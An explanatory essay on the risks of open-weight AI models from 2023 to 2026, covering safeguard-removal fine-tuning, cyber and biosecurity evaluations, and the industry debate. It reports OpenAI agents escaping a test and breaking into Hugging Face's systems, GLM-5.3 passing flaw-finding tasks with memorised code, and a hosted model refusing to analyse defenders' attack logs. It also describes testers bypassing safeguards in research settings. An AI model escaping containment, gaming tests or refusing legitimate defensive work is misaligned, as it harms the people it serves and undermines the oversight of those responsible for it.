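In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, after carrying out much of the risk assessment that Seger and colleagues wanted. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, observe that developers had often tested whether the released version refused dangerous requests, although an attacker could change that version. They therefore fine-tuned the larger model to remove its refusals and make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, who was skilled and could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch.

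The altered model lost its trained safeguards, refusing almost no unsafe requests, but kept its general abilities. In biology, it scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's internal tests. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In hacking, o3 matched or beat the altered model on every test, and neither completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" in either field.

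OpenAI also considered marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. This reasoning is close to the argument Shevlane and Dafoe rejected, that publication matters less when others publish too. Wallace and colleagues pointed out that a series of small advances could bring open models to a dangerous level without any single release making much difference, so they advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

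The assessment also probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models. But their training data was limited and their tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran some of the tests, but OpenAI judged the overall risk of its own product.

James Zhang describes a more general difficulty with such tests, which is that they can show an AI system is dangerous but cannot show it is safe. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, made this point to Canada's House of Commons in February 2026. That month Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang also finds that government bodies recognise withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear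 mechanism for deciding when to use it.

### How long closed models stay ahead

If open models soon match closed ones, withholding a model's weights gives society only a short time to prepare. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts allowed at each task. AISI also had the models attack simulated networks, including a corporate network where the attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

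GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the simulated network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated that it trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. OpenAI had delayed GPT-2's release for about as long when students at Brown released a comparable model.

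The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far than GLM-5.2. Safeguards hardly hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers easily got past the refusals.

These results support the worry about safeguards more than the claim that openness favours attackers. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so AISI measured only the ability to attack. Zhang cites an early survey in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term. But defenders can use open models too. AISI notes that organisations can run them privately, without the developer changing or withdrawing them. Its Model Transparency team needs access to weights for some of its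 safety research, so the substitutes Seger and colleagues proposed had not removed the need for open weights.

AISI warned that its estimate might not hold for the much stronger closed models released in April 2026, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld a Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability, which supports the premise that some models are too dangerous to publish at first. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was an early test of how quickly open models would catch up. AISI evaluated it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

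In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the best models did so 20 times on average. K3 was well behind the frontier, but it could sometimes attack a small, weakly defended network without human help.

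### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Seger and colleagues had suggested that developers avoid giving a model a dangerous ability when outsiders could easily remove its safeguards. Stability AI had done something similar by removing inappropriate images from the training data for later versions of Stable Diffusion. In October 2026 Moonshot tried this approach with hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice environments but kept general coding skills. Moonshot did not want its open models to advance the overall frontier of hacking ability.

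Moonshot's cuts to its model's hacking skills had a modest effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the released model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, K3, which had solved only 33.3 per cent. DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, which limits how much Moonshot's restraint could achieve alone.

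General coding skill probably explains much of what remained, since a model that understands programs well can also find their weaknesses. OpenAI had seen even less effect in biology. It roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, but the model's biology scores were not substantially lower than those of a similar model trained without that reduction.

Removing material from a model's training data has one advantage over training the model to refuse, which is that users cannot simply switch the missing ability back on, but they may still be able to teach it to the model. Wallace and colleagues thought that further training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might make gpt-oss more dangerous than their tests showed.

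## The case for open weights and the test of marginal risk, 2023–2026

On 31 October 2023, the software non-profit Mozilla published a joint statement defending openness in AI. It came about a month after the GovAI-led paper and a day before the British government opened a summit on AI safety. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng. They accepted that people could misuse openly available models, but argued that the same was true of proprietary ones and that public access and scrutiny tend to make technology safer. They also warned that hurried regulation could concentrate power.

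### Scrutiny, power and licences

The claim about scrutiny draws on the record of open-source software, and Shevlane and Dafoe had warned that this record may not carry over to AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that outside access still has value. Researchers, auditors and journalists can use published weights to look for harms that the developer missed. Some research, such as simulating how people behave online, including abuse, needs a model without safety filters. Companies also regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat the experiments done on them. But weights alone reveal little about the training data, which researchers need to trace the source of a model's biases.

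LeCun was more concerned about power. That same week he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. He expected AI systems to become people's main source of knowledge and culture, so he thought such control would itself be a catastrophe. Elizabeth Seger, who led the GovAI paper, has called preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues add that a closed model's developer alone decides how it may behave, whereas anyone with an open model's weights can choose differently. They also worry that many products could depend on one model and fail together.

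Ng and Jeremy Howard opposed proposals to require government licences for building powerful models. Ng told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Howard, who had reported the academics' complaints about GPT-2, made a fuller argument in a July 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that the developer of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer, cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. If regulators demanded that guarantee, developers would have to keep the weights private. The licensed companies would still be able to use the full models themselves and would grow more powerful than everyone else. Howard wanted governments to regulate harmful uses instead.

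His point about incumbents holds even if nobody is lobbying in bad faith, since a large company can afford a licence more easily than a small one. But regulating use is harder than he suggests when people run a model on their own machines, where regulators cannot see what they do with it. LeCun also had an interest in the outcome, as Meta had just built its AI strategy around Llama 2.

David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker challenged the argument about power on different grounds in their 2023 paper *Open (For Business)*. They argued that even the most open AI leaves computing power, large datasets and the main development tools with a few companies, which can profit from openness because outsiders improve their models for free and rent their servers to run them. Kapoor and colleagues largely accept this. They expect open models to increase competition among companies that build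 applications, but not among those that supply chips and computing. They estimate that training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million chip-hours, or about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Someone who downloads Llama 2 avoids that cost and can keep running the model without Meta's permission, but still depends on Meta or another rich developer for the next one.

### Five properties and six steps

Kapoor and colleagues also tried to explain why studies of the dangers had been so contentious. Most of the paper's 25 authors came from universities, but some worked for Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and EleutherAI, which publish or host open models.

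According to Kapoor and colleagues, open models differ from closed ones in five ways. More people can access them. Users can customise them more freely, including by removing safeguards, and can adapt and run them on their own hardware. The developer cannot take back copies that people already have, and usually cannot see or moderate how people use them. The same property often brings both a benefit and a risk. For example, running a model locally allows a hospital to process patient records without sending them to another company, but it also allows a fraudster to avoid monitoring.

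Whether a release is dangerous depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of closed models, web search and other tools people already have. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk and applied them to two kinds of misuse as of early 2024.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states search for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
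| 2. Existing risk | Attackers already had automated tools, some of them free | Photoshop and face-swapping came first; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for people who report bugs | Platforms can remove images, but the software has spread widely |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Vast numbers of images; fine-tuned models let non-experts target a particular person |
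| 5. Ease of defending against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Nobody can recall the general models, but platforms can remove versions made for this purpose |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and better models don't greatly change the balance | People will keep misusing existing models, however safe new ones are |

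They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second. They also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. For example, Seger and colleagues had described how attackers might use open models for hacking, but had not shown how much this would add to existing risk.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study may still be right. Their framework also does not weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. Its practical effect depends on who has to supply the missing evidence. If critics must demonstrate marginal risk before anyone restricts a model, developers will release most models while the evidence is thin, and they cannot reverse those releases if later evidence shows that the risk is real.

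### What the biosecurity experiments compared

The dispute over biological weapons shows why the baseline matters. In 2023, Anjali Gopal and colleagues at MIT asked 17 participants to pretend they were trying to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. The participants questioned the largest Llama 2 model and a version fine-tuned to remove its refusals. The original usually refused, but the altered version gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed.

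This was good evidence that Llama 2's safeguards were easy to remove, but it did little to establish marginal risk, because no comparison group tried the same task with only the internet. Kapoor and colleagues note that information about dangerous pathogens was already online.

Two studies published in January 2024 included that comparison. In one, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had small teams plan a biological attack over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts who scored the plans found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were.

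OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. The biologists' version did not refuse dangerous questions, so it was a reasonable stand-in for an open model without safeguards. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither increase was statistically significant.

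However, OpenAI compared groups of about 25 people, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, and RAND's sample was small too. Both studies measured planning and information, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack. If so, even a real improvement would be less dangerous. The results also apply only to the models of 2023, which came long before Anthropic's doubts about Claude Opus 4.6.

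The US government took a similar view of the early evidence. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence on marginal risk, compare it with set thresholds and be ready to act if models crossed them.

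The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the main argument against this approach, which is that small additions can accumulate. If each new model raises the risk by 5 per cent over the one before, the risk doubles after 15 releases (1.05<sup>15</sup> is about 2.08). An assessor who compares each model only with its predecessor would still never find an increase above 5 per cent. OpenAI's own testers had given a similar warning about gpt-oss. The objection applies to only one way of using the framework, because Kapoor and colleagues let assessors choose other baselines. An assessor could compare every release with the situation in a fixed year, or set an absolute limit.

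### GLM-5.3 and the six steps

In August 2026 a Chinese model challenged the assumptions behind the low rating for software flaws. Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Selected security partners used it in controlled environments while Z.ai worked on its safeguards. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), a much shorter delay than the nine months OpenAI had taken to release GPT-2 in full.

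Criminals or governments might use the model to find flaws and then write exploits, programs that take advantage of them. GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In Z.ai's tests, it scored 84.5 per cent at finding known flaws, just ahead of the best closed models. At exploiting flaws in hardened software, it scored 54.4 per cent, compared with 78.0 for the best closed model and 24.4 for its own predecessor, GLM-5.2. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws but had not intended its skill at exploiting them to grow so much, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI. Cornelißen puts the minimum hardware requirement at 217 gigabytes, which is too much for an ordinary laptop but not for a rented server.

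Some of this risk already existed. In June, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported researchers' concern that GLM-5.2 was making advanced hacking cheaper. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the testing centre CAISI, found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to manipulate than other Chinese open models, but warned that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. In the week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the security company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government.

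On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that CAISI put the model about four months behind the American frontier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index from the research group Epoch AI and found a longer lag, near the top of the AI Security Institute's range for GLM-5.2.

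Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders in April. Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 per cent of attempts, Mythos Preview in 6 per cent and GLM-5.2 in none. Fasano and colleagues also bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, depending on the technique, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. These simulations did not run any attack code, so they measured whether the model would help with an attack, not how much damage it could do.

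The release added a good deal to what GLM-5.2 already offered. It added no new ability beyond that of the best closed models, but it made a similar ability available to people whom Anthropic would have refused or banned. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do.

They also accepted that it could help defenders, and an incident in July had shown how. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems, where they carried out tens of thousands of actions. Hugging Face asked a commercially hosted model to analyse the logs, but it refused on safety grounds. According to *When guardrails go wrong*, the company then used GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials and other sensitive data away from an outside supplier. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) concluded that a model's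 national origin and the strength of its guardrails are poor guides to its value for security. OpenAI and Anthropic let registered organisations use their strongest hacking models, so a defender with approval might not need open weights, but Hugging Face needed help during an attack.

Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some about 40 years old. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes 1,097 of them as medium to high in severity, while Axios calls over 1,000 critical or high. Finding a flaw protects people only after someone writes a fix and users install it, and attackers can act quickly in the meantime. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote an exploit for a publicly known flaw for $20.40. A commentary in Lawfare argues that governments should focus on these defences because keeping dangerous models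 from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle".

GLM-5.3's real ability remains uncertain. The security company Irregular asked it to carry out 13 simulated attacks. It refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. But *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, the model used code memorised from training in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. It might therefore do worse on software that was not in its training data.

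OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned in August that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, treated such warnings as predictions that events could disprove. On 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, he wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". Blanco reported that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos itself had leaked in April.

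Later that month, there was a wave of critical software flaws and a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. On 30 October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view, but said he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive period of repairs. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from Firefox users, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it.

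The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence against smaller harms, because an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer, and investigators may never learn which model wrote the code. Two months is also a short time to judge an irreversible release.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The American industry had taken sides before GLM-5.3 appeared. In July Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price, and the Trump administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, as Stanford did with Alpaca.

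On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, published Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which opposes such restrictions. Google and OpenAI soon signed too, but Anthropic did not. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business.

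Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, can strengthen competition and give customers more control. Both sides wanted targeted measures against unlawful distillation and acknowledged that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

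The signatories and Amodei disagreed about whether attackers or defenders would gain more from a dangerous ability. The signatories argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent teams will find and fix more weaknesses than a few closed companies can. They also argued that relying on a few closed models is itself a risk, since each is a single point of failure. Amodei thought attackers were at least as likely as defenders to gain more. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. The signatories' main example was hacking, where defenders can use the same tools to find and patch flaws, so each side may be right about its own example.

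They also differed over what should happen before a release. The signatories asked governments to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms. Amodei wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and said the tests should determine whether open models pose a greater risk. Tests can detect a dangerous ability before anyone uses it, whereas a rule applied only after demonstrated harm comes too late for weights that are already public. But as Amodei acknowledged, the tests would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's cooperation.

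Both positions serve the commercial interests of the companies that hold them. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft rents out servers, and many smaller signatories build products on models that they would otherwise have to pay for. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Amodei conceded that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, though he said this had never been his aim. He also called for tighter controls on chip sales to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals and deprive Nvidia of customers. Google's and OpenAI's signatures are harder to explain this way, since both companies earn money from closed models.

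Z.ai had a financial incentive to keep publishing weights. By late June its shares had risen more than 2,000 per cent since their January listing, as GLM-5.2 attracted attention, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. The shares fell 3.6 per cent on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and delayed the release of its weights.
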